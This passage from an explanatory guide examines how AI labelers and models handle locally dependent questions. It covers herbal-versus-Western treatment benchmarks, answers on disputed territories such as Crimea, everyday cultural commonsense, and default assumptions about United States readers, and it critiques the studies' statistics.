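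HealthBench's rubric expected examples of antidepressants such as sertraline. Dey and colleagues object that these drugs aren't available in India without a prescription, and that a chatbot shouldn't suggest prescription medicine without a consultation. But sertraline needs a prescription in the United States too, so the countries don't really differ here. Avoiding drug names may be a sensible rule for a chatbot anywhere. It is more important that the answer make clear that the woman asking needs to see a doctor soon, whether she lives in Mumbai or Boston. If that advice comes after a list of remedies, she may try the remedies first.

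The same difficulty affects the interpretation of *Africa Health Check* (Nimo, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The paper cites an estimate that about 80% of Africa's population relies on traditional herbal medicine for primary care. Its dataset contains more than 130 pairs, each matching one of ten African countries with a herbal remedy. In one test, three medical language models were given a patient scenario, and the probabilities they assigned to a herbal remedy and a Western treatment were compared. Without examples or special instructions, the models favoured the Western treatment in about 73% to 80% of cases.

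Nimo and colleagues treat this preference as cultural bias, which is fair only if the two treatments work equally well. They kept remedies for which published studies reported comparable results and no serious safety concerns, but acknowledge that the treatments may not be equivalent in every case. The models may also have assigned higher probabilities to common drug names simply because those names appear more often in English text than names like *Vernonia amygdalina*.

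In a second test, five models chose from two herbal remedies and two Western drugs. The full question named the patient's country and condition and asked for the most appropriate traditional plant.

| Model | Right herb | Wrong herb | Share of herbal choices that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 49.5% | 48.7% | 50% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 47.9% | 37.1% | 56% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 48.9% | 37.2% | 57% |
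| UltraMedicalLLM-8B | 47.9% | 37.1% | 56% |
| UltraMedicalLLM-70B | 52.4% | 37.8% | 58% |

Guessing between the two herbs would be right half the time, so the models had mostly learned to pick a herb without knowing which one was correct. Some models made the same kind of mistake with Islamic finance. Adding cultural remarks with no medical content to the options raised OpenBioLLM-70B's score by another 10 points, which suggests it was responding to the remarks rather than using medical knowledge. All five models are small or dated by 2026 standards, and current ones may know more about these plants.

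An AI labeler that rewarded any mention of a local plant remedy would be worse than one with a Western default if the remedy didn't work, because the patient would lose time and money. The study didn't measure harm to patients.

A developer can guard against this by asking what supports the local version of each claim. A current national guideline, a list of available drugs or a hospital's prices can justify a different recommendation. Local custom can justify different wording or discussing a remedy that many readers already use, but replacing a proven treatment also requires evidence that the substitute works equally well. Nimo and colleagues give the example of a chatbot answer about malaria in Nigeria that mentions bitter leaf, a widely used remedy there. An answer that discusses bitter leaf and still tells the patient to get a test and antimalarial drugs could be the best one for a Nigerian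 reader. Because malaria can kill within days, an answer that recommends the leaf instead of those drugs should be rejected in every country.

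## Checking questions about disputed territories

The country-swap check works for questions about contracts and statins because each country sets the rules that apply there. But when the question is which country a disputed territory belongs to, changing the reader's country mostly changes which claim the reader grew up with.

Asking which country a disputed territory belongs to still looks like a factual lookup, since the expected answer is one country's name and databases have a field for it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it knows, took its answers from Wikidata. An audit found that Wikidata listed Loaita Cay, one of the Spratly Islands, under Vietnam, although China and the Philippines also claim it. A model that answered "the Philippines" would have lost a point for choosing a different claimant. The researchers dropped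 that question and accepted Wikidata's choice in other disputed cases.

### Four questions about Crimea

"Which country does Crimea belong to?" combines at least four questions, and each has an answer that people can check.

| Question | Answer for Crimea |
|---|---|
| Who controls it? | Russia, which annexed it from Ukraine in 2014 |
| Who claims it? | Russia and Ukraine, whose constitutions both list it as their territory |
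| What do international bodies recognise? | In 2014, the UN General Assembly affirmed Ukraine's borders by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions |
| What must maps show? | In Russia, the law requires maps to show it as Russian |

A Russian official and a Ukrainian official could accept every row in a database and still disagree about whose territory Crimea is, because they disagree about what gives a country title to land, which no database can settle.

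A database can record a territorial dispute without endorsing either claim. *Ontological Foundations of State Sovereignty* (2025) proposes recording which state has publicly recognised whose sovereignty, along with the document in which it did so. The database can then hold rival claims without contradiction, and readers can see how much support each has.

### What BorderLines measured

Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, built the first large test of how language models answer these questions. Their dataset, BorderLines, has 726 multiple-choice questions in 49 languages about 251 disputed territories from a Wikipedia list. The questions ask which claimant a territory belongs to, in English and in each claimant's main language. For Ceuta, a city in North Africa that Spain controls and Morocco claims, a model answers in English, Spanish and Arabic.

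The researchers used three measures. Recall is how often the English answer names the country in control. Consistency is how often a model gives the same answer in two different languages. Bias compares how often it names the controller in the controller's own language (Con) and in the other claimants' languages (Non):

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{\text{Con} - \text{Non}}{\text{Non}}$$

An unbiased model scores 0. Recall and bias cover only the 161 territories with a single known controller. All figures in this table are percentages.

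| Model and prompt | Recall | Con | Non | Bias | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 43.5 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-3 | 62.3 | 62.1 | 45.5 | 36.5 | 67.6 |
| GPT-4 | 79.5 | 76.9 | 63.2 | 21.6 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4 as a UN peacekeeper | 80.1 | 74.6 | 67.7 | 10.2 | 72.3 |
| GPT-4 as a claimant's citizen | 80.1 | 80.6 | 60.3 | 33.8 | 63.7 |

GPT-4 gave different answers in about 29% of comparisons between languages. The paper calls GPT-4 more biased than GPT-3, but that comparison uses a GPT-3 score of 17.0, which the researchers calculated by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers. When they used both models' written answers, as in the table, GPT-4 was less biased.

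GPT-4 said Crimea belonged to Russia when asked in Russian and to Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian. Both answers mentioned that other countries reject the annexation. With the peacekeeper prompt, which told the model to follow a territory's internationally recognised status, GPT-4 chose Ukraine in both languages. The prompt failed on the Golan Heights, which Israel controls and most countries recognise as Syrian. GPT-4 still chose Israel in Hebrew and Syria in Arabic.

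The recall measure counts the country in control as the right answer, so a model that followed international recognition perfectly would lose points on the Golan Heights. The prompts also instructed GPT-4 to choose a claimant and avoid answering "unknown", so its answers were probably more one-sided than they would be in an ordinary chat. This forced choice makes the test fairly similar to labeling, where a labeler usually has to choose one answer.

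Giving models documents can make their answers more consistent, especially when the documents are in several languages. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reran the questions with Wikipedia passages attached. GPT-4o's consistency fell from 79.9% without passages to 77.2% with passages in the language of the question. Consistency rose for Command-R, a weaker model, from 64.2% without passages to 74.3% with passages in the question's language and 78.7% with passages in all the relevant languages.

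In one test on the Spratly Islands, GPT-4o received the same neutral English passage with questions in Vietnamese and Chinese. It concluded that the islands were Vietnam's when asked in Vietnamese and China's when asked in Chinese.

### What has changed in newer models

Newer models answer more consistently about some famous disputes. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, on 24 political questions. When asked who owns Crimea, eight chose Ukraine. Six of those eight, including GPT-5, kept that answer when the researchers translated the question, reworded it or added arguments for Russia.

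On Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim, eight of the nine models sided with India, but seven of those eight reversed their answer on at least one of three wordings. One possible reason for the contrast with Crimea is that most governments have taken a side on Crimea, so a model can repeat a widely held position. When the researchers asked about disputes in both sides' languages, models switched sides in 36.7% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, for example, supported Greece over the Aegean islands in Greek and Turkey in Turkish. Most of these questions were about which side was "justified", which invites an opinion more than "belongs to" does.

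The language of a prompt also affects the answers of 2026 models. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025, since updated with models such as GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), Guey, Zhang and colleagues asked models how much they agreed with statements about US–China tensions. Each statement also appeared in reverse, so a model that agreed with everything would score zero. On a scale from −2 (pro-China) to +2 (pro-US), all 11 models moved towards China in Mandarin, by 0.84 points on average. The average shift in Portuguese was only 0.12, so the effect is mostly specific to Mandarin. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the language of a question changed how three models assessed the war in Ukraine.

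The developer's country mattered most on questions of sovereignty. In the study by Guey and colleagues, the gap between US and Chinese models was 1.50 points on Taiwan and 1.08 on the South China Sea, compared with 0.14 on the dollar's dominance. The scores measure attitudes to policy, so they don't show which country a model would say owns a territory. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, found a similar division in older models, whose answers to plain factual questions mostly followed the language of the prompt, while their answers about East Asian disputes depended more on where the model came from.

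*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) tested 17 models on ten questions about Taiwan in English and Traditional Chinese. GPT-5.2 passed all ten in both languages, and DeepSeek R1 passed none. The paper reports language bias in 15 models, but its results table shows a difference between languages for only 12. DeepSeek Chat had the largest difference, passing five questions in Chinese and one in English. The paper reports a p-value of 0.046 for this difference, but an exact test gives 0.125.

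The scoring matters more than the sample size here. Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature, and an answer passed only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government. Answers containing phrases such as "province of China" failed automatically, so an answer that quoted Beijing's claim to explain the dispute could fail. A test written in Beijing could rank the same models in nearly the opposite order.

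All these newer tests cover well-known disputes. They don't show whether current models have become consistent about the many smaller territories in BorderLines.

### Maps that change with the viewer

Map companies have long dealt with this problem by showing different borders to different people. *See how borders change on Google Maps depending on where you are* (Yanofsky, 2014) gives the example of Arunachal Pradesh, which India administers and China claims. Google showed it as Indian to users in India, as Chinese to users in China and as separate from both to users in the United States. According to PhoneArena's *Google Maps could show political borders based on geographical location*, Google and Apple showed Crimea as Russian to users in Russia, to comply with Russian law, and as neither Russian nor Ukrainian to users in the United States.

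The practice is now easy to copy. The mapping company MapTiler publishes sample code that looks up a visitor's country from their IP address and chooses which borders to display. TomTom, a competitor, argues that developers lose credibility when a map doesn't match the borders its main audience knows. Google (2009) described its policy as meeting local expectations while keeping every point of view easy to find.

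These companies clearly treat a border as a fact that depends on the audience. Their behaviour is weaker evidence that borders should be treated this way, since they are partly obeying laws and protecting sales. A map also has to show a solid or dashed line, whereas a chatbot can explain the dispute in a sentence.

One objection is that users may not know their neighbours see something different, as Yanofsky points out. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch accept that models may adapt to cultural norms but argue that giving people different "facts" about territory deepens divisions between them. The practice also lets a government change the answer by passing a law. Location is a poor guide to a person's views as well. For example, a Ukrainian visiting Moscow would see Russia's version.

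Other mapmakers made different choices about Crimea. The broadcaster WGBH reported that Rand McNally followed the US State Department and showed Crimea as part of Ukraine, while National Geographic shaded it differently from both Ukraine and Russia.

### Three standards for the better answer

A labeler judging answers about a disputed territory can require the same answer for every reader, the official position of the reader's country, or a description of the dispute.

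A chatbot that gives the same answer everywhere can't confirm Russia's claim to a student in Moscow and Ukraine's claim to a student in Kyiv. This standard is also the easiest to test, but someone has to choose the rule behind the answer. Crimea belongs to Russia under a rule based on control, but to Ukraine under one based on recognition. Neither rule gives the Spratly Islands a single owner, because several countries hold different islands and no claim is generally recognized. Following one government's position, as Rand McNally did, always produces an answer, but every reader then gets an answer based on that government's foreign policy.

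Following the official position of the reader's country is useful when the reader has to satisfy a local authority. Someone publishing a school atlas in Russia needs to know what Russian law requires, whatever they think of it. This standard fails when the reader's country is unknown, and the language of the prompt is a poor guide to it. It also assumes that people agree with their government. A labeling scheme can easily adopt this standard unintentionally. The one in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) counts local laws and "locally recognized historical conclusions" as regional consensus, so a national map law could make a disputed border look settled.

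A description of a territory's control, claims and recognition can be accurate for every reader, so it is the best default when the reader's purpose is unknown. It works much less well in an online form with one box for "country". It can also create a false balance if it presents a claim with little international support as equal to a widely supported one. Some readers regard any mention of a dispute as taking the other side. The radio station WFDD reported that Google angered Iranians by showing both "Persian Gulf" and "Arabian Gulf".

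Checking whether a description is neutral is also difficult. When Li, Luo and colleagues asked people and GPT-4o which claimant a Wikipedia passage favoured, their answers agreed poorly. An AI labeler may therefore be unreliable at spotting slanted descriptions.

Developers sometimes mix these standards. Under the training instructions for *Jais 2* (2026), a family of Arabic-focused models, responses should be balanced on geopolitical disputes and also fairly represent "the country's" legal and historical claims. If both aren't possible, the model must refuse.

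A preference label reflects one of these standards but doesn't record which. For example, the possible answers to a question about Crimea might be "Ukraine", "Russia" and a description saying that Russia controls it, both countries claim it and most governments recognise it as Ukrainian.

| Labeler's standard | "Ukraine" or "Russia"? | "Russia" or the description? |
|---|---|---|
| Same everywhere, by recognition | "Ukraine" | Description |
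| Same everywhere, by control | "Russia" | "Russia" |
| Official position, reader in Kyiv | "Ukraine" | Description |
| Official position, reader in Moscow | "Russia" | "Russia" |
| Description of the dispute | Neither | Description |

Choosing the description over "Russia" fits three of the five rows. A reward model trained on that label could learn to prefer balanced answers, internationally recognised borders or Ukraine's side, and these preferences lead to different answers about other territories. The first comparison is worse for a labeler who wants a description, because they have to choose between two answers they would reject.

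Refusals add another possible explanation for a labeler's choice. In *Echoes of Power* (2025), one model answered "Does Taiwan belong to China?" by describing the dispute, while DeepSeek declined and offered to talk about maths and coding instead. A labeler who chose the description might value balance or just want an answer.

Developers can't assume that human voters favour balance either. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined votes from LMArena, a website where people compare two chatbot answers. The sample included 81 votes, excluding ties, on political or historical disputes where at least one answer took a side. One-sided answers won 54% of these votes and answers with several viewpoints won 46%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the votes don't show whether people chose an answer for its position or its writing.

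Comparing two territories can help reveal an AI labeler's standard. A developer can ask it to choose between "Ukraine" and "Russia" for Crimea, and between "Syria" and "Israel" for the Golan Heights, in each claimant's language and in English. Always choosing Ukraine and Syria fits a standard based on international recognition, while always choosing Russia and Israel fits one based on who controls the territory. Always choosing Ukraine and Israel fits neither standard, but it matches the 2019 position of the US government, which recognised Israeli sovereignty over the Golan Heights and rejected Russia's annexation of Crimea. If the choices change with the language, the labeler isn't applying one standard to all readers.

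## Checking questions about everyday local knowledge

People who disagree about a disputed border may know exactly the same facts, but answers to questions about ordinary life differ mostly because people live in different places. A parent in Osaka knows the school year starts in April, and a parent in Sydney knows it starts around the end of January. Common breakfasts and wedding presents also vary from place to place. Naming the place usually settles such questions, as it does for the drinking age, but often there is no statute or guideline to look up, and the correct answer is whatever most people there do.

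Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues call this kind of knowledge cultural commonsense in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense* (2024). One of their examples is that wedding dresses are typically red in China, India and Vietnam but not in Italy or France. Another is that people expect visitors to bring a gift in Romania, Japan and Russia but not in the United States or Finland. Locals rarely write such things down because everyone around them already knows them, so a language model has less text to learn them from.

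### Asking residents for the correct answer

The usual method is to ask several residents separately and count their answers. Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *BLEnD*, asked five people from each place. Each person could give up to three short answers, or say that the question didn't apply to their culture. Local reviewers then removed answers from people who had misread the question and merged different wordings of the same answer, such as "go to bed" and "sleep". On average, 3.16 of the five people gave the most popular answer to a question.

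Asking five people is enough to identify a nearly universal custom, but not to reliably tell which of two common customs is more widespread. Suppose 60% of a country's people eat bread for breakfast and 40% eat rice. If five randomly chosen residents each name the food they eat, most of them will say rice about 32% of the time. With 25 residents, the chance is still about 15%.

Residents may also disagree because customs vary within a country. For *Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026), five people from each of five Indian regions answered 611 questions. A region was counted as having an answer only if at least four of its five people agreed. All five regions had an answer to 132 questions, and those answers matched on 52 of them (39%). The regions differed, for example, on the usual gift for new parents, which was jewellery in the north, bangles in the south, and clothes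 in the east and west.

The 39% probably understates agreement, since the researchers treated "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers. Questions on which some region had no official answer are weaker evidence of regional differences, because even if 80% of people in every region followed the same custom, at least one of the five regions would miss the four-out-of-five threshold 78% of the time.

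Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, checks whether a shared answer exists before estimating it. As Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) explain in *Carefully Considering Culture*, the method compares every pair of respondents across many questions. If one pattern accounts for most of the agreement, each person n gets a "competence" score c_n for how closely they follow it. The consensus answer to question m is then an average weighted by those scores:

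$$\tilde{y}_m = \frac{\sum_n c_n R_{nm}}{\sum_n c_n}$$

Here R_nm is person n's answer on a numerical scale. Suppose three people with competence scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 answer 4, and two people with scores of 0.2 answer 1. The weighted answer is 3.6, while the plain average is 2.8. But, as with MACE's reliability scores, careful people from a minority group can get low "competence" scores.

If no single pattern dominates, a developer should look for smaller groups that agree, such as people from the same region. If there are none, the developer can record how many residents gave each answer. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises tests that instead treat the majority answer as the truth and all others as noise. Residents should also check the answers, since AI judges in *CulturalRiddles* (2026) rejected 25–29% of valid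 alternative answers.

### The gaps BLEnD found

BLEnD covers 16 countries or regions and 13 languages. Native speakers from each place wrote questions about food, sport, family, education, work and holidays. The researchers removed duplicates and questions that made sense in only one country, which left 500 templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" They then replaced "your country" with each place's name.

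The resulting dataset has 15,000 short-answer questions and 37,557 multiple-choice ones, or about 52,500 question-answer pairs. It covers far fewer separate facts, because 500 templates for 16 places give only 8,000 combinations. The total is higher because it counts English and local-language versions separately and reuses many questions with different wrong options.

Myung and colleagues tested 16 models on short-answer questions in the local language. Average accuracy was 79% for the United States, 69% for Spain, 51% for Iran, 21% for northern Nigeria and 12% for Ethiopia. GPT-4, the best model, scored 32 points higher on South Korea than on North Korea, although both sets of questions were in Korean. Many of its wrong answers about North Korea described life in South Korea.

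Language explains part of the gap between countries. Models did better in the local language than in English if the local language had plenty of online text, such as Spanish or Chinese. They did better in English on questions about places where people speak Amharic, Azerbaijani or Sundanese. A low score in Amharic may therefore reflect a model's weak Amharic as well as a lack of information about Ethiopian life.

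In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended BLEnD to more than 30 combinations of language and culture and found the same pattern. The table shows the percentage of short-answer questions that GPT-4.1 answered correctly for some of the new places.

| Place | Local language | English |
|---|---|---|
| France | 78.6 | 67.4 |
| Japan | 66.4 | 54.0 |
| Basque Country | 46.0 | 53.6 |
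| Ireland | 41.0 (in Irish) | 60.0 |
| Morocco | 31.2 | 43.4 |

Switching to English raised GPT-4.1's score on Ireland by 19 points, so some of its errors in Irish came from difficulty with the language rather than missing knowledge. Its score on Morocco stayed low in English, which suggests that missing knowledge was more of the problem there.

Scoring may exaggerate some gaps. An answer counted as correct only if it matched a resident's wording after software removed grammatical endings, and this matching works badly for some languages. When people regraded one team's Persian answers, the score rose by 18 percentage points. The top-ranked short-answer entry averaged 59.5%, the same as GPT-4.1, even though it used a newer model, GPT-5.2, with retrieved local documents.

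GPT-4.1 scored about 93% on the new multiple-choice questions, whose wrong options came from other countries. An AI labeler chooses between two answers, which is more like multiple choice than like writing an answer, so it may do better than the short-answer scores suggest. But the multiple-choice questions name the place, which many real prompts don't. Newer models may also have trained on the original BLEnD, which has been public since 2024. Some entries got perfect scores on its older questions, so a developer should test labelers on new ones.

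### Quiz questions in newer models

In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (July 2026) tested newer models on questions that people had written for quizzes. They used 3,300 multiple-choice questions on 110 topics in six European languages, plus another 5,340 in French only. They tested 30 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

On the shared questions, average accuracy was 51% in English and French and 45–47% in Italian, German, Spanish and Dutch. Guessing would give 25%. The correct answers were the same in every language, so a model that got a question right only in English had the fact but couldn't use it reliably in the others. Some models had larger gaps. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 52% in English and 44% in Spanish.

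The models did best on subjects that encyclopedias cover well, such as history and geography, and worst on music, films, celebrities and news. All 30 models correctly gave the diameter of a golden sphere in the Indian town of Auroville, but only four correctly said what appears on a pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, receives from a merchant. Five French speakers outscored the models on the models' six worst topics. The speakers' scores fell as the questions got harder, while the models scored close to chance even on the beginner questions.

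Larger models did better overall but had the same weaknesses. These results are useful evidence about cheap labelers that a developer might run in-house. They provide little evidence about the strongest closed models, which the study didn't include, and the study tested knowledge of films and celebrities rather than local customs.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

The strongest evidence on how accurately recent closed models represent customs comes from *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, September 2026), which compares model estimates with survey data. In the survey, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, including kissing, talking and reading a newspaper, were in each of 10 situations, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. The researchers named each society in turn and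 asked four models to estimate its average rating for all 150 scenarios.

They then measured two kinds of error. A model can rank societies correctly but make them too similar, or it can get the size of the differences right but assign them to the wrong societies. In the table, "spread" is the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies, divided by the standard deviation in the survey. The correlation measures how well the model identified which societies were more accepting of a behaviour. Both figures are averages over the scenarios.

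| Model | Spread compared with the survey | Correlation with the survey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 |

The models' answers differed between societies less than half as much as the survey answers did. The models were also often wrong about which societies were stricter, since a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation. Correcting for sampling noise raised the correlations only to 0.26–0.40. The models did much better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar.

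Prompts in the local language helped modestly. In a test with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, they raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in spread, depending on the model. In a smaller test with four societies, the extra spread matched the real differences better in two models but not in the other two. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, and none of the models reproduced that difference in either English or Arabic.

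The survey used convenience samples of people who were easy to recruit, not a cross-section of each society. On average, 70% of a society's participants were students, and the mean age was 28. Some of the models' apparent errors could therefore be correct estimates for the wider population. To check this, Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 specifically about university students. The correlation between its estimates and the students' ratings rose only from 0.28 to 0.30.

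They also found that averages for students alone correlated at 0.98 with averages for all respondents, but this is less reassuring because most respondents were students. Answers about belief in God and two other values correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with nationally representative surveys, which is better evidence. The samples probably capture broad differences between societies, but a developer shouldn't treat any one society's rating as exact. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered without step-by-step reasoning, so the results may understate what those models can do.

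### Missing knowledge and wrong defaults

A model may give a Japanese reader the American answer because it hasn't learned the Japanese one, or because it defaults to the American one when the prompt doesn't mention Japan. More local data can fix the first problem, and naming the country in the prompt may be enough to fix the second.

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a wrong default. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered "orange", but it answered "green", the usual colour in Japan, when the question mentioned Japan. Across seven models and several languages, accuracy was usually more than 10 points higher when the question was in English and named the country than when it was in the local language and didn't. The largest gap was 68 points, for a small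 model and Bengali. Because the two versions also differed in language, some of that gap may reflect the model's weak Bengali rather than a wrong default.

The norms study also tested the models' defaults by not naming a society. In three of the four models, the resulting ratings were closest to the model's estimates for the United States, and in the fourth the United States came second. The models were defaulting to inaccurate estimates of Americans' answers, so their ratings weren't especially close to the answers Americans had actually given.

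When models default to American facts, they often give the local fact as well. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions in 12 languages without naming a place. Outside English, 50% of answers included the American fact, compared with the 26% expected from countries that share that fact. Only 6.5% of answers replaced the local fact with the American one, while 17.5% gave the correct local fact and unnecessarily added the American one.

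Both problems can affect the same topic. When Madhusudan and colleagues named an Indian region in their questions, eight models gave fully correct answers 13–21% of the time. Most of the other answers were partly correct, often with unnecessary detail. When the researchers named no region and offered answers from several, the models chose the central Indian answer 25–46% more often than expected.

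### Asking with and without the country

A developer can separate the two problems by asking a question with and without the country's name. In Japanese, "When does the school year start?" and "When does the school year start in Japan?" should both get the answer "April". September is a common answer for other countries.

| Japan named | No country named | Likely problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
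| April | April | None | None |
| April | September | Wrong default | State the country or ask the reader for it |
| September | September | Missing knowledge | Add local sources or ask residents |

Asking in Japanese matters because the language is a strong clue to the country. Spanish is a weaker clue, as it was for medical questions. In English, an answer of "September" that doesn't name a country shows the model's default, but it is wrong only for readers in some places.

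The developer should judge a model on many questions and ask each one more than once. Suppose a model answers 85 of 100 questions about Japan correctly when they name the country. When they don't, it answers only 55 correctly, all from the same 85. Naming Japan therefore fixes 30 of the 45 errors, and correcting the other 15 requires better information.

Some of those 15 may still be defaults. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that, among models that were usually right when the prompt named the place, the more accurate ones gave the American answer in a larger share of their remaining errors. If a wrong answer is the American one, the developer should try another local cue before concluding that the model lacks the fact. Veselovsky and colleagues found that adding a single word, such as the name of a local dish or currency, greatly reduced the gap.

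The developer should also ask both versions in English. If a model answers a question about Japan correctly in English but not in Japanese, it has learned the fact but needs better Japanese. If it fails in both languages, retrieved documents may help. One team in the study by Ousidhoum and colleagues found that retrieval improved answers about Japan and Ethiopia but sometimes worsened those about the United Kingdom and the United States.

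Naming the country has a drawback for open-ended requests. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked for short stories, stating the country made the results slightly more alike and more stereotyped. This matters little for a question about a school calendar, but a labeler told that the reader is Japanese could favour any answer that mentions cherry blossom. The developer can check for this by adapting the vocabulary test for the patient in Leeds.

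## Testing an AI labeler for United States and English-language assumptions

A household socket supplies about 120 volts in the United States and about 230 in India. If someone asks for the voltage without naming a country, a model that replies "120 volts" has written a US-specific answer. A labeler compares both answers and picks one, which is a different task from writing one. A model could write "120 volts" by default but detect the missing country when "230 volts" appears beside it. It could also write an answer that covers both countries, then choose "120 volts" when it must pick one of the two.

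Most of the evidence, including Wang and Suresh's study of institutional frameworks and the gap between US and international scores in medicine, is about how models write answers, so it doesn't show which answer a labeler would choose. But the answers a model writes do limit what any labeler can achieve. If 80% of a model's answers assume the United States and a developer samples two of them independently, both will assume it in 64% of pairs, and even a perfect labeler will have no local answer to choose in those pairs.

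### How often models write American answers

The August 2026 study *WildSEEK* evaluates answers to 3,077 questions that real people had asked chatbots in English, on subjects such as money, health and law. The grader first checks each question for a clue to the country, such as a US state, an American W-2 tax form or the NHS. If there is none, it applies the rule described earlier and fails any answer that presents American institutions or laws as the norm without a warning. One failing answer replied to "Do government agencies hire appraisal trainees?" with a list of American agencies.

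The study separates factual questions, which a single source can settle, from analytical ones, which require comparison, advice or judgment. The table shows how often each model's answers failed.

| Model | Factual, no search | Factual, with search | Analytical, no search | Analytical, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2% | 9.1% | 13.4% | 9.5% |
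| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% | 21.0% | 9.5% | 20.6% |

Without web search, the average failure rate was 9.9% for factual questions and 8.7% for analytical ones, so models did no better on the questions that look most objective. Search raised the overall rate from 9.1% to 13.1%, but its effect varied by model. The paper reports no significant effect for GPT-5.4 or Claude, but it used a test that could detect only reductions. Claude's rate roughly doubled with search across thousands of questions, which is far too large an increase to be due to chance.

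These percentages cover every question, including ones like "Foods high in protein", where the country hardly matters, so the failure rate among questions that do depend on the country must be higher. But an AI judge, GPT-5.4-mini, did the scoring, and even people find American framing hard to identify. Two of the researchers reached a kappa of only 0.28 on it, and 0.40 after discussing their disagreements. The judge matched the human labels on 83% of 31 examples. Because failures are so rare, if the judge wrongly flagged 5% of acceptable answers, about half of the failures it reported without search would be mistakes.

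Another AI judge might have given very different rates. In *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had eight AI judges read the same 100 English answers about food, festivals and customs. One judge called 10% of the answers culturally unbiased, and another called 99% unbiased. The WildSEEK percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often American framing occurs.

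*LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) also measured answers, but used 419 questions for which location matters, such as a request for reliable mobile carriers. When four models had no information about the user, most of their answers assumed the United States or another Western country, and only a small share assumed a non-Western one. On average, 9.8% of answers suited the country the researchers had assigned to the user. That figure is low partly because the question alone didn't identify the right country. The more important result is that the models usually assumed a Western country without saying so.

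When the researchers stated the user's country, 99.7% of answers suited it, so the models could adapt. When they supplied only an earlier conversation that hinted at the country, 82.6% did. In one failure, a user who had discussed the *Dictionary of Canadian Biography* and volunteering "here" then asked for the best law school "in the country", and GPT-5.4-mini recommended Harvard, Yale and Stanford.

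### Judging with and without a description of the reader

Malaviya and colleagues found that AI judges agreed with each other more when they had follow-up questions and replies that described the reader and the request. The extra information also changed which model won, even though the models' answers stayed the same. Each cell of this table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the first model, then the percentage won by the second. The rest were ties.

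| Models compared | AI judges, no context | AI judges, with context | People, no context | People, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39–53 | 54–46 | 40–49 | 41–51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 47–47 | 45–55 | 59–38 | 46–36 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 55–39 | 47–53 | 39–54 | 37–50 |

With context, the AI judges reversed their verdict on two of the three pairs and turned a near-tie into a clear lead for Llama. In each pair, the people preferred the same model with or without context, but they judged only 100 questions per pair, so the study could have missed small changes. Context didn't reliably bring the AI judges closer to people, since the two groups still preferred different models in two of the three pairs.

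The replies covered topics ranging from budget to expertise. The experiment therefore shows that an AI judge's verdict can depend heavily on its assumptions about the user, but not that it defaults to an American when the user is unspecified.

The same researchers also looked at which readers default answers suit. GPT-4o wrote answers without knowing anything about the reader, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how relevant they would be to different kinds of people. It rated them more relevant to people from Western cultures, people with middle or high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. It also rated them more relevant to readers with a basic understanding of the subject than to experts.

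This part of the study also examines answers. The AI rater may share the assumptions it was used to detect. The researchers compared its ratings with people's on 25 questions for each of three traits. The correlation was 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income, so the finding about income is the least reliable. All these models date from 2024.

### Errors that local readers notice

A labeler with no preference for American answers can still choose badly if it doesn't notice problems in answers about other countries. *JuICE* (2026) measures the ability to notice such problems, using 1,050 long answers (stories, creative ideas and practical advice) written for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, in English and in each country's main language.

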